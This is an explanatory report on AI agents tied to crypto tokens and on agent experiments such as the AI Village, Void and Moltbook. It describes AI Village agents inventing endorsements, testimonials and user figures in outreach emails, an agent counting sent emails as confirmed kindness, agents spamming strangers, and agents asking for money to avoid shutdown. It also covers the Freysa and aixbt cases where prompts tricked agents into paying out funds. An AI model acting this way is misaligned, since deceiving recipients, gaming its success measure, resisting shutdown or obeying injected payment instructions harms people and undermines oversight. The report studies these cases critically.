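| After the 10 SOL purchase | 40 | 805 million | 50 SOL | 10 |
| When the curve is full | 115 | 280 million | 411 SOL | 85 |

If one SOL cost about $143, the launch value of 28 SOL matches the $4,000 that Squiffs reports for GOAT. This suggests that GOAT started from the same settings.

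At the new price, a wallet app would show the buyer's 268 million tokens as worth 13.3 SOL. But if the buyer sells them all back, the price falls along the same curve and the program pays out 10 SOL, less fees, because that is all that was paid in. This gap widens as more people buy, and by the time the curve is full, the token's market capitalisation is nearly five times the money paid in.

When the curve has taken in 85 SOL, the token "graduates", and the SOL and the remaining 206.9 million tokens move to an ordinary trading pool. For tokens launched in late 2024, that pool was on the exchange Raydium. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) found that the daily share of pump.fun tokens that graduated stayed below 2% throughout the last quarter of 2024.

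### What the wallet was worth

Truth Terminal's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth a little over $1 million when the price reached $0.52 on 20 October. This is why it has been called the first AI millionaire.

Constant-product arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of that a seller could have collected. Suppose GOAT's pool had started with 85 SOL and 206.9 million tokens, nobody had added to it since, and SOL had stayed at $143. For the price to climb from its level at graduation to $0.52, buyers would have had to take out nearly all the tokens, leaving about 2.2 million tokens and $1.14 million in SOL. Selling the wallet's 1.93 million tokens into that pool would bring in around $535,000 before fees and push the price down to about 15 cents. Under these assumptions, all GOAT holders together could not have got more than $1.14 million out, although the token's market capitalisation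 was $520 million.

The real market was deeper than this, because other traders can add money to a pool or open new ones, and a token this popular trades in several places. Lazar guessed that by 25 October enough people were trading that the wallet's tokens could have sold for a good part of their stated value without moving the price much. The wallet may well have been worth several hundred thousand dollars in cash, but the larger figures for the token as a whole are a poor guide to how much money anyone could have withdrawn.

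Small pools also weaken the LessWrong reconstruction's claim that the episode shows AI successfully manipulating markets. One of its examples is the token Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours of Truth Terminal endorsing it on 21 October. On a new pump.fun curve, a purchase of 4.2 SOL (around $600) raises the price by 30%. The reconstruction does not give the size of Russell's pool, so a handful of the account's followers may have been enough to cause the rise.

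### How much the agent did by itself

Ayrey set the bot's general direction by choosing its training text, although he may not have foreseen where it would lead. The bot's stated goals, which included fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the "Goatse Singularity", match that text. Ayrey told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. This is possible, and a program with few abilities of its own could get things done this way. But he had started the project because he liked this kind of material, so he needed little persuading.

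The model wrote the posts, but accounts differ on how they reached X. Lazar, drawing on Ayrey's description, says the bot could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. Blockworks says Ayrey approved the tweets. Ayrey told CIP that he selects "branches": the model produces several possible continuations, he picks one, and the model continues from there.

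Ayrey influences the output by picking branches, just as the astronomer does by publishing only CometDesk's funniest drafts. If a model mentions a coin in one draft out of twenty, a person who reads ten drafts has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that mentions it.

One piece of evidence suggests that selection mattered less than this in October. After users raised concerns about the promotion, Ayrey wrote that "100%" of the bot's branches were now "coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. If every draft promoted coins, he could not have produced the theme by picking drafts. The likely cause is that the model was reading replies from hundreds of people who wanted it to promote their tokens, and these replies made up much of its context. But his comment describes the period after the endorsement, so it does not show what the drafts looked like at 1:28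 on the first night.

Ayrey also controlled the bot's money. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its tokens, which Lazar calls pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth over $800,000 at the time. Together with the bot's 1.93 million, this comes to about 0.3% of the supply, the same share that Blockworks found. Blockworks reports that other people had given Ayrey and the bot all of these tokens.

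So the man who chose among the bot's drafts held a token whose price depended on them. He told people he had not traded it, to avoid an unfair advantage, according to Blockhead's *Truth Terminal and the Birth of $GOAT*. That is to his credit, as is having been openly identified with the bot since before the grant. He still had a conflict of interest, because holders also gain when the price rises, and only his restraint kept him from trading on the bot's posts for profit.

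Either Ayrey or X could stop the account at any time. Meta could not, because Ayrey was using a Meta model that anyone can download and run, whereas ChaosGPT's operator depended on OpenAI. Ayrey had no control over the token, because GOAT would have kept trading even if he had switched off Truth Terminal.

The bot wrote the jokes that inspired the token and, when asked, a message of support. It did not create GOAT, hold the keys to the wallet or publish without Ayrey. Lazar considers the episode important but says it was not a case of AIs acting without human involvement. He is interested in how bots and people provoked responses from each other, as Fi, Truth Terminal and the coin-promoting accounts did. His view seems right, and it would still hold if Ayrey had approved every word.

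Buyers had reasons to believe the bot was more independent than it was. Blockworks observed that investors could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had been working up to it for months. At one point the price plummeted because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. The inference was poor, since language models can misspell words, but the fall shows that part of the price depended on people believing a machine wrote the posts. Anyone who launches a token around an AI account therefore has a financial reason to overstate the account's autonomy, and many such tokens followed GOAT.

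### Plans for a legal owner

By late October Ayrey had said he would set up a legal entity with transparent governance to manage Truth Terminal's holdings. Lazar reports a more ambitious plan, in which the bot itself would have legal authority over its wallet, but doubts that the American tax authorities would accept this arrangement.

An ordinary company or trust can own a wallet that people manage under written rules. This would separate the bot's tokens from Ayrey's own and make someone answerable for spending them, but people would still make the payments. Giving the bot that authority would require a court or tax office to accept decisions from a program whose output depends on which drafts its operator chooses and who is writing to it that day. Lazar notes that the law currently treats an AI agent as software that its deployer operates, and asks whether that should change for an agent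 that supports itself for years with its own resources. Truth Terminal was a long way from that in 2024, because Ayrey had to make any payment for it.

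## AI influencer accounts in cryptocurrency markets, 2024 to 2026

Truth Terminal got its money largely through luck. A stranger created the GOAT token, and other people gave the account its coins. Developers soon tried to produce the same result deliberately by issuing a token alongside an agent's account, so that the agent's posts would attract buyers and trading fees would pay for the agent.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) traces this wave to October 2024, when the launch platform Virtuals Protocol began issuing tokens for agents. The combined value of agent tokens peaked in January 2025. Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works for Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They have some reason to want the sector to look healthy, which makes their findings, most of them unflattering, easier to believe.

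### How a token pays for an agent

When a developer sets up an agent on Virtuals, the platform gives it a wallet and sells its token on a launch curve like GOAT's. Buyers pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's token, so demand for any agent's token adds to demand for VIRTUAL. Blockworks' *Virtuals Protocol Token Transparency Filing* lists trading fees among the things that support the platform's development and operations. By September 2025, people had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals.

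Trading fees depend on how much people trade, whether the price rises or falls. Suppose the astronomer who runs CometNight issues a token for it and receives 0.5% of every trade. A careful post about a comet's brightness prompts $20,000 of trading and earns her $100. A post hinting at a collision with Earth prompts $2 million of trading and earns her $10,000.

Some of the attention these accounts receive comes from other agents. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reproduces exchanges on X in which crypto agents talk to each other. In one, an account asks how "fractal neural networks" could find self-similar patterns in market data, and another replies that they are perfect for finding such patterns. Someone who looked only at the number of replies might mistake these exchanges for public interest.

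### aixbt, a market commentator

aixbt comments on crypto tokens on X in the character of a purple frog. It launched on Virtuals in late 2024 and gained over 300,000 followers in under three months, according to Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*. In BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, an engineer called Cygaar explains that software collects posts from crypto accounts and combines them with blockchain records, and the language model turns the findings into readable text.

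The account posted over 2,000 replies a day to people who tagged it, or about one every 43 seconds. Khemani put the chance that these replies were fully automatic at 99%. His best evidence is this pace and the public logs that show the software drafting, evaluating and posting each reply. He also found the account describing an English football title race that was a year out of date, a typical mistake for a model relying on old training data. The mistake suggests that a model wrote the reply, but a person could still have approved it without noticing the error.

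aixbt also published a post of its own at about ten past each hour. These posts had no public logs, so a person could have written them and scheduled them in advance. Even if the model wrote every word, the developers chose which accounts and which parts of the market it read about. Khemani warned that projects could pay them to put favourable material into the model's context window. He offered no evidence that anyone had, and thought the developers probably did little more than choose the sources.

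In December 2024, the MIRA token went from nothing to a market capitalisation of $70 million within hours. aixbt posted about it and got the project's purpose wrong. Khemani thinks an automated account could easily make this mistake when so little information existed, but the developers had still chosen the sources from which the account learned that MIRA was popular. He also praises aixbt for avoiding small, risky tokens, but its post about MIRA, which was only a few hours old, seems to contradict this.

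aixbt's own token had one use. It gave access to a research terminal, which took 600,000 tokens to activate, then worth over $200,000. In mid-January 2025 Khemani put the token's market capitalisation at over $400 million. By 29 July 2026 it was $14.47 million, according to Williams (2026), in *aixbt by Virtuals 1-Day Trading Volume Tops $4.60 Million (AIXBT)*, a fall of about 96%.

### Luna and Zerebro

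Luna, the best-known agent on Virtuals, had the persona of a K-pop idol. *I interviewed Luna* (2025), the transcript of a video interview, credits it with token launches, corporate internships and live music partnerships. The $17 million valuation in the title most likely refers to the market capitalisation of Luna's token.

The interview presents Luna as autonomous, but Luna's statements about its autonomy are as unreliable as Liv's were about Meta's staff. An account whose appeal rests on independence can also be expected to claim it. The model may well have written Luna's answers, but Luna's makers had decided that it would be an idol with a token, and any internship also needed a company that wanted the publicity.

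Zerebro's developers presented it as an artist that released music and images as well as posts. It is hard to tell how much of this the model decided. The developers chose the persona and issued the token, and the public blockchain records only the transactions of Zerebro's wallet.

### ai16z and the Eliza software

ai16z parodied the name of Andreessen Horowitz, which people often shorten to a16z. It began in October 2024 as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a pool of money whose token holders vote on how to run it, and it had an agent that was meant to trade the pool. The project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the investment firm.

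The underlying software, Eliza, is free for anyone to use. Its developers describe it in *Eliza* (2025) as an "operating system" for agents that interact with blockchains. Its loop resembles OpenClaw's, but Yu and colleagues report that Eliza can add wallet balances and prices to the prompt, and that the model's available actions may include swapping one token for another.

An Eliza agent can trade only if its operator installs a trading plugin from a registry of more than 90, so the same software can run one agent that trades and another that only posts. Outsiders can't see which plugins an operator has installed.

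Observers can't tell from a transaction whether the software or a person signed it. Yu and colleagues examined four projects with public wallets, including ai16z and aixbt, and could not confirm that any of them traded without human help. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. The agent and its creator both have access to the X account and the wallet's private key, so either could have made a given post or trade.

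Khemani suggests running such agents in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. This could reveal that a person was typing the hourly posts, but not that a developer had fed biased data to a genuine model.

Two teams that make the software were frank about its limits, though both would gain from claiming otherwise. The Eliza team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that few agents on its platform were capable of advanced execution.

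The market capitalisation of ai16z's token reached $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025, but the treasury that the AI agent was supposed to trade never held more than about $23 million. By 30 November 2025 the treasury held about $139,000.

### When people took an agent's money

Freysa, which launched in November 2024, was a game in which players tried to talk an AI agent out of its funds. Its makers gave the agent a pot of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and instructed it never to pay the pot out. Players paid a rising fee for each message, and most of the fee went into the pot. After several hundred failed attempts, one player won about $47,000 by confusing the model about what its payment function was for.

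Freysa's makers set its goal, rules and fees, and the model decided only whether to release the money. It still had more control over a wallet than Truth Terminal, whose payments Ayrey made. The makers could have written code that blocked every payment, but then nobody could have won.

aixbt lost money in March 2025 without having invited anyone to try. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the dashboard its operators used and queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer funds. The agent sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. The maintainer said that this was "not a result of agent manipulation", as The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported. He is right that the attacker broke into a control panel and did not trick the agent in a public reply. But the agent apparently still acted on the false instructions, and a human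 approval step for payments would probably have stopped the transfer. CyberMaterial reports that aixbt's token fell 15.5% after the theft, to 9 cents.

### Whether followers and holders made money

BeInCrypto reported in January 2025 that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens, of which 48% had risen afterwards, with an average return of 19%. The average would be about 19% if, for example, 52 of every 100 tokens fell by 20% and the other 48 rose by 61%, and someone who bought only a few of them could then easily lose money. The report also did not state a holding period or compare the returns with those of other tokens, even though agent tokens as a group were close to their peak.

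Khemani cites an analysis of a week of aixbt's posts, which found that its mentions pushed prices up, mainly for AI tokens worth less than $100 million, but that most tokens returned to normal trading within hours. He also points to a large exception, PIPPIN, which rose over 600% after a post on 9 January, so followers would have had to guess whether a given token would be a similar exception.

Researchers have studied human influencers more carefully than AI ones. A study by Ken Merkley and colleagues, described by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, examined about 36,000 tweets from 180 prominent crypto influencers over two years ending in December 2022. Tokens rose by an average of 1.83% in the first day after a mention, then began to fall. Cumulative returns averaged −2.24% after ten days and −6.53% after thirty. Losses were larger when the influencer claimed to be an expert,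 especially one with many followers.

These tweets predate agent accounts, and aixbt may have chosen tokens better or worse than people did. But an account that posts every hour to hundreds of thousands of followers creates the same timing problem, because most of the gains go to whoever buys first.

People could also buy the agents' own tokens, and the evidence on this is much better. Yu and colleagues reconstructed the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets that held tokens from eleven projects on Solana, through February 2026. This table shows four of the projects. For ai16z and Aiccelerate DAO, the last column is the average result multiplied by the number of wallets.

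| Token's project | Wallets | Median result | Share in profit | All wallets combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | about −$166 million |

Most of the $191.7 million combined loss in the study came from Aiccelerate DAO, which accounted for about 1% of the wallets. The typical holder of the better-known tokens lost a few dollars or a few cents. Some of these small losses may not reflect real purchases, because the method cannot distinguish buying a token from receiving it as a gift.

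The combined figure also does not show how much money moved between holders. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. This implies that winners gained about $2.2 billion in total and losers lost about $2.4 billion. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern to the payouts of pyramid schemes but stress that they are not accusing the platforms of running one.

The agents' tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL fell by 54% from peak to trough between October 2024 and November 2025. The platform's token, VIRTUAL, fell somewhat less than the agents' tokens, from a peak of $5.07 in January 2025 to $1.14 about a year later, Spirkovski reports in *VIRTUAL Rallies 28% as AI Token Sector Leads Crypto Market Recovery*. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Virtuals accounts for about 90% of the combined value of 13 projects with listed tokens, and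 most of the others are worth under $1 million.

These figures don't measure how many of the accounts still post in late 2026. An account can keep posting after its token has become nearly worthless, because running a model costs little, and people may go on trading a token after its account has stopped posting. People still traded $4.6 million of aixbt's token in one day in July 2026.

### Eliza Labs against X

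An agent that depends on its token also depends on the platform where people read its posts. In June 2025, X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs, the company behind the Eliza software, and of its founder, Shaw Walters. Eliza Labs sued that August, claiming that X had gathered technical information from the company, demanded an expensive licence, and then removed it from the platform while xAI launched competing products. The operator of a suspended agent would keep its software and wallet but lose the audience that supports the token's price.

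The case ended before a judge decided whether X had acted unlawfully. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that the two companies agreed to drop all claims. The Texas federal court dismissed the suit on Eliza Labs' own motion, although the headline of MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) could suggest that the company lost. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so Eliza Labs cannot bring the same claims again. It leaves unsettled whether a company that runs its own AI account on its own platform, as X does with Grok, may shut out the makers of rival agents.

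### What the law on paid promotion asks of operators

A human commentator who recommends a stock they own has a conflict of interest. An AI agent's operator can have a worse one, because the token may fund the agent itself. If aixbt posted something accurate but negative about agent tokens, the post could reduce the income that keeps the account running. If its developers kept whichever prompt brought in the most trading, its posts would become more flattering even if no one asked for that.

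Under Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933, anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to publicise a security must disclose the payment and its amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission has applied this rule to crypto. In 2022, Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle a case over her failure to disclose the $250,000 she received for an Instagram post about a token. If a project paid aixbt's developers to feed the model favourable material, the developers would probably have the same duty, even though a model wrote the posts.

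Section 17(b) fits the agent business poorly in other respects. SEC staff stated in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, which puts many of these tokens outside the rule. The rule also concerns payments from other people, whereas operators often earn money from tokens they issued themselves. The Federal Trade Commission's broader Endorsement Guides call for anyone who endorses a product to disclose financial ties that the audience would not expect, and since 2023 they have covered virtual endorsers.

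The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) comes closest to addressing the conflict of interest in promoting a token while holding it. Its market abuse rules, which have applied since 30 December 2024, treat it as manipulation to take a position in a crypto-asset, voice an opinion on it in the media and profit from the effect on its price without disclosing the conflict at the same time. In the United Kingdom, an authorised firm generally has to issue or approve a crypto promotion, a condition that an agent posting 2,000 unreviewed replies a day could hardly meet.

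Disclosure is harder for an agent than for a person because anyone can send tokens to a public wallet. GOAT reached Truth Terminal this way, and an operator could learn only in the morning that its agent holds a coin it praised overnight. It is unclear whether an unrequested gift counts as taking a position under MiCA, but the software could check the wallet before each post and add a notice if the post mentions a token in it.

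## The AI Village: agents that raise money and write to strangers, 2025 to 2026

The people behind most crypto agents earned more when their agents drew attention, which gave them a reason to exaggerate what the agents did on their own. The AI Village is easier to study. Sage, a non-profit, gives a group of AI agents a goal, lets them use the open internet and publishes the logs. Since April 2025 the agents have raised money for charity, opened shops and sent hundreds of unsolicited emails.

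Donors pay for the project, so Sage may have an interest in presenting it favorably. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by a donor who had decided to give $100,000, suggests that funders of AI safety should provide about $4 million a year. But Sage's staff have written at length about the agents' failures, and outsiders have used the logs to reconstruct some of them.

### Several computers and one goal

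Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts about AI, originally proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and letting each one pursue its own goal in its own way, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Sage began with four models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and gave them all the same goal. Each had its own computer, and they shared a group chat where viewers could also write.

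The agents run in the same kind of loop as OpenClaw's. At the start of each session, the software loads the current goal, recent chat messages and a memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and works from that.

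The Village agents mostly used ordinary websites, clicking and typing as a person would, which made simple tasks hard. AI Digest, the Sage website that hosts the project, reports that for weeks several agents repeatedly typed an email's subject into the recipient field and its body into the subject line.

The four agents ran for about two hours a day. By 2026 there were 27, running eight hours a day. Sage changes the goal every one to three weeks and occasionally lets the agents choose their own.

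### The first fundraiser

The first goal, on 2 April 2025, was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents searched the web, o1 made a comparison spreadsheet, and the group chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated that saving a life this way cost $3,500, after looking at figures from GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities by cost-effectiveness. The agents later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union who could not give to an American charity.

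The campaign ended on 9 May, its 38th day, having raised $1,984. Helen Keller International received $1,481 from 17 supporters, and Malaria Consortium received $503 from nine. The agents gave these figures in a final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money. Their target had been $3,500 for each charity, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given as the cost of saving one life. Sage rounds the total to $2,000 in its headlines.

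Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the fundraising page on the donation site JustGiving, sent a press release and ran a Twitter account. Its most popular tweets were a parody in which executives of a mosquito company panic about malaria donations.

The other agents had trouble with online accounts. o1 commented on Reddit to build up the standing it needed to post in relevant forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot before it had enough. The Claude models refused to tick boxes that read "I am not a robot". On the last day, the team could not use either of its Twitter accounts because of suspensions or access problems.

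Viewers both helped and distracted the agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors, it made up the address, and a human had to explain why the message would not go through. Other viewers asked for a game of Wordle, maths exercises in Spanish and an OnlyFans page, and the agents attempted all three. Sage started moderating the chat sooner than it had planned. Its staff also replaced three of the four models with newer ones, urged the agents to stop writing planning documents, and told GPT-4.1 to go to sleep because it kept producing incorrect reports about the others.

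A year later, Tekofsky wrote in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) that the donations had come mainly from people watching the agents. The $1,984 is therefore better evidence that viewers enjoyed the experiment than that the agents could persuade strangers to care about vitamin A.

### Invented endorsements

In October 2025 Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the Claude models emailed non-profits to promote it. For their next goal they built a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of them contained errors or invented claims. The models had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

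One non-profit, Heifer International, replied and declined the tool in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 treated the polite refusal as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer was using it around the world. Kozobarich quotes an email in which an agent claimed that the tool had cut Heifer's manual screening time by 90%.

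Tekofsky searched the models' reasoning and memory files and found no stated intention to deceive. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof but did not connect them. Kozobarich argues that memory files encourage this, because a summary keeps the conclusion and drops the doubt that went with it. Once "Heifer validated the tool" was in the file, it was in the context window for every later email.

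Memory can't be the whole explanation, since the emails about the puzzle game became less accurate in the same way without a misread reply to cause it. After five or ten fairly accurate messages, most of the Claude models began to invent details. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up exercise, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added testimonials from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made up user numbers, and the only reasoning it recorded was that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails usually contain endorsements and figures, so a model that writes one will tend to include them whether or not it has any. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, but GPT-5 also sent only seven and invented endorsements in some.

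The project's automatic summaries are less reliable than its logs. In one AI Digest summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the non-profits never responded, although Heifer had refused twice.

### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, gave the agents a holiday goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he asked for as many as possible by the end of the week and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents soon began thanking people by email. By Christmas Day, Claude Haiku 4.5 had counted 157 acts. The only confirmed warm reply came from a woman with a chair-caning business.

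One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the internet. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, extracted the sequence of events from the Village's public data. At 18:37 UTC on 25 December, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. The software ended the agent's sessions several times while it was filling in the form. At 18:43 the agent announced that the act was complete, on the evidence that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

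The email praised Pike's software and books for several paragraphs. Pike posted it on Bluesky, a social network, with a message attacking the AI industry's use of money and resources, and said he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." to the email he received. Dan Abramov, a well-known JavaScript developer, asked the agent to tell the other agents that spamming people was not kind. After a similar message from Claude Haiku 4.5, Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, published *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic letter of thanks to the AI industry.

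The message to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5, AI Village" and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, but he had never asked for the email. Willison thinks the signature made things worse in one respect, because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

Willison mainly objects that software contacted strangers without any human review. He argues that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. Binksmith replied that the agents needed email accounts for real tasks such as running a shop, and that the emails probably wasted very little time. He is likely right about the time, but the recipients who complained were not objecting to the lost time. Binksmith also conceded that Sage should have acted two months earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty.

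On 26 December Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and later that day it barred them from submitting code or comments on GitHub. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. Preventing this would have meant removing the agents' access to the open internet, which Sage had set out to test.

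### The second fundraiser

On 2 April 2026, the project's first anniversary, Binksmith gave the current agents the original goal again. He recommended a widely known charity, and they chose Doctors Without Borders. In *Hello from the AI Village!*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself to the Effective Altruism Forum as an AI. It described the charity as a cause the agents had "collectively identified as high-impact" and did not mention Binksmith's advice.

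| | Spring 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 days | 23 days |
| Models at the start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Could viewers write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Emails to strangers | Allowed | Only with Sage's approval |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |

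If the 17 donors in 2026 had each given the 2025 average, they would have raised about $1,300. So the fall came more from smaller gifts than from fewer donors, though one or two large gifts in 2025 could have raised that year's average substantially.

Tekofsky gives two main reasons for the drop. Viewers could no longer join in, so fewer people followed along, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. She calls the Village a field experiment and rejects the conclusion that the 2025 models were better at raising money. The newer agents built several websites, a promotional video and games. The world had also changed between the runs, so to measure the effect of the models alone, Sage would have to run old and new ones at the same time, for the same charity and under the same rules.

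The agents also lost time by mistakenly believing, for nearly two weeks, that the 2025 total was $232, the amount on one agent's page. They celebrated when they passed it. Binksmith corrected them on the thirteenth day. One agent, gemini-3-1-pro, then published *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, a correction to its earlier appeal.

That same day, Sage introduced a tool that let the agents request approval to contact strangers. A bug lost the first day's requests, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), and later approvals were slow. Kozobarich agrees that the rules made outreach harder, but she thinks the agents also avoided it. They expected people to distrust an AI that asked for money, so they put much more effort into donation links and receipts that people could check than into finding donors.

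Tekofsky overstates the change by presenting the closed chat as a way to see what the agents could do with full autonomy. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until a supporter called Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also suggested making a game and pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading because the agents had not written them personally. The agents fixed such problems quickly, but they relied on a human to find them.

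### Void, one agent with one name

The Village agents take their names from the models that run them, so a new model arrives under a new name and has to learn the project from scratch. Void, an agent on Bluesky, has kept the same name and personality while its operator has changed the software beneath it. Cameron Pfiffer built Void while applying for a job at Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, and has developed it since June 2025, according to his *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence*. *The State of Agents on ATProto* (astral100, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Void had posted more than 44,000 times, or about 200 times a day, and had nearly 2,000 followers.

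Void's profile describes it as a "memory-augmented digital entity" and names Pfiffer as its administrator, so readers can tell that it is an AI and whom to complain to. This disclosure is voluntary. Bluesky has tools for labelling bots, but *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (Swift, 2026) notes that the platform does not enforce their use.

In *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, a post that Pfiffer asked it to write, Void describes how it works. Like an OpenClaw agent, it has a persona text and a heartbeat. It can also search a database of past conversations, and the software can load notes about the user Void is answering. Void's account deserves more trust than Liv's did because Pfiffer has published the code, so anyone can confirm that the agent has these kinds of memory. Void also wrote the README, but no one can confirm from the code its claim that *void* is a "continuously evolving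 digital consciousness".

The README also lists "Just Exist" as Void's fundamental directive. In practice, the software sends Void each mention and reply, and the model either answers or declines to. Pfiffer can also list accounts, typically other bots, that get an answer only 10% of the time, which would help stop two agents from replying to each other forever.

Void can edit its own memory, so Pfiffer has tried to protect its character. The published instructions, in *a digital person for bluesky*, require the model to obey direct tasks from the administrator and to ignore anyone else who asks it to change its persona. As with OpenClaw's template, a model might fail to follow these instructions. Pfiffer has also set Void up to publish its memories as public records, which would help an outsider notice a change that he missed.

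*Void 2*, a post from a second account, reports that Pfiffer moved Void to a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and that several "shards" now share a core memory and persona while handling different conversations. Someone who argues with one shard may get an answer from another that has the same persona but wasn't part of the argument.

### What the humans decided

| | Village fundraisers | Christmas emails | Void |
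|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Sage, though the agents chose the charities | Sage, though the agents chose to send emails | Pfiffer |
| Who chose the words? | The models, sometimes at viewers' suggestion | The models | The model, with a persona that Pfiffer controls |
| Who approved publication? | Nobody in 2025; in 2026 Sage, for unsolicited outreach | Nobody | Nobody, post by post |
| Who held the account and the money? | Sage supplied the email accounts, the agents opened others, and donation sites handled the money | Sage | Pfiffer |
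| Who could stop it? | Sage and the platforms | Sage | Pfiffer and Bluesky |

Sage's researchers provide only tasks and goals, according to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, and AI Digest describes the agents as working "almost entirely autonomously" after the opening message. These descriptions are fair for the agents' choice of words and clicks, but they leave out the model replacements, corrections and nudges. The agents also had no control over donations, unlike those described in Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026), which asked strangers for money to avoid being shut down.

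The wording of the goal mattered more than any of these interventions. Binksmith asked for as many acts of kindness as possible and for confirmation that each was welcome. Confirmation was slow and depended on other people, so the agents instead measured success by the number of emails they had sent, which they could check within seconds. Neither Sage nor the agents asked Pike whether he wanted the email.

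After the complaints, Sage restricted whom the agents could contact but kept setting goals that rewarded quantity. In April 2026 it again asked the agents to raise as much money as possible, and they did most of their promotion on sites where other agents post. Tekofsky found that one of these sites, a blogging platform called ClawPrint with 37 writers, had 187,460 comments, of which Claude Opus had written 187,270.

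## Moltbook, a social network for agents, 2026

Moltbook, the best-known site where agents write mainly for each other, opened in late January 2026 and listed 2.85 million agents five weeks later, compared with 37 writers on ClawPrint. As on Reddit, members post in topic forums, called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. Only AI agents are supposed to take part, while people watch.

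Moltbook followed Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI accounts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Chirper's agents as preset, whereas Moltbook's came from thousands of separate owners who chose the models and wrote the persona files. Those files stay on the owners' machines, where Moltbook cannot read them, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Researchers therefore had little data beyond the posts and their times, and they disagree about how much of the activity came from agents acting alone.

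### How agents joined and posted

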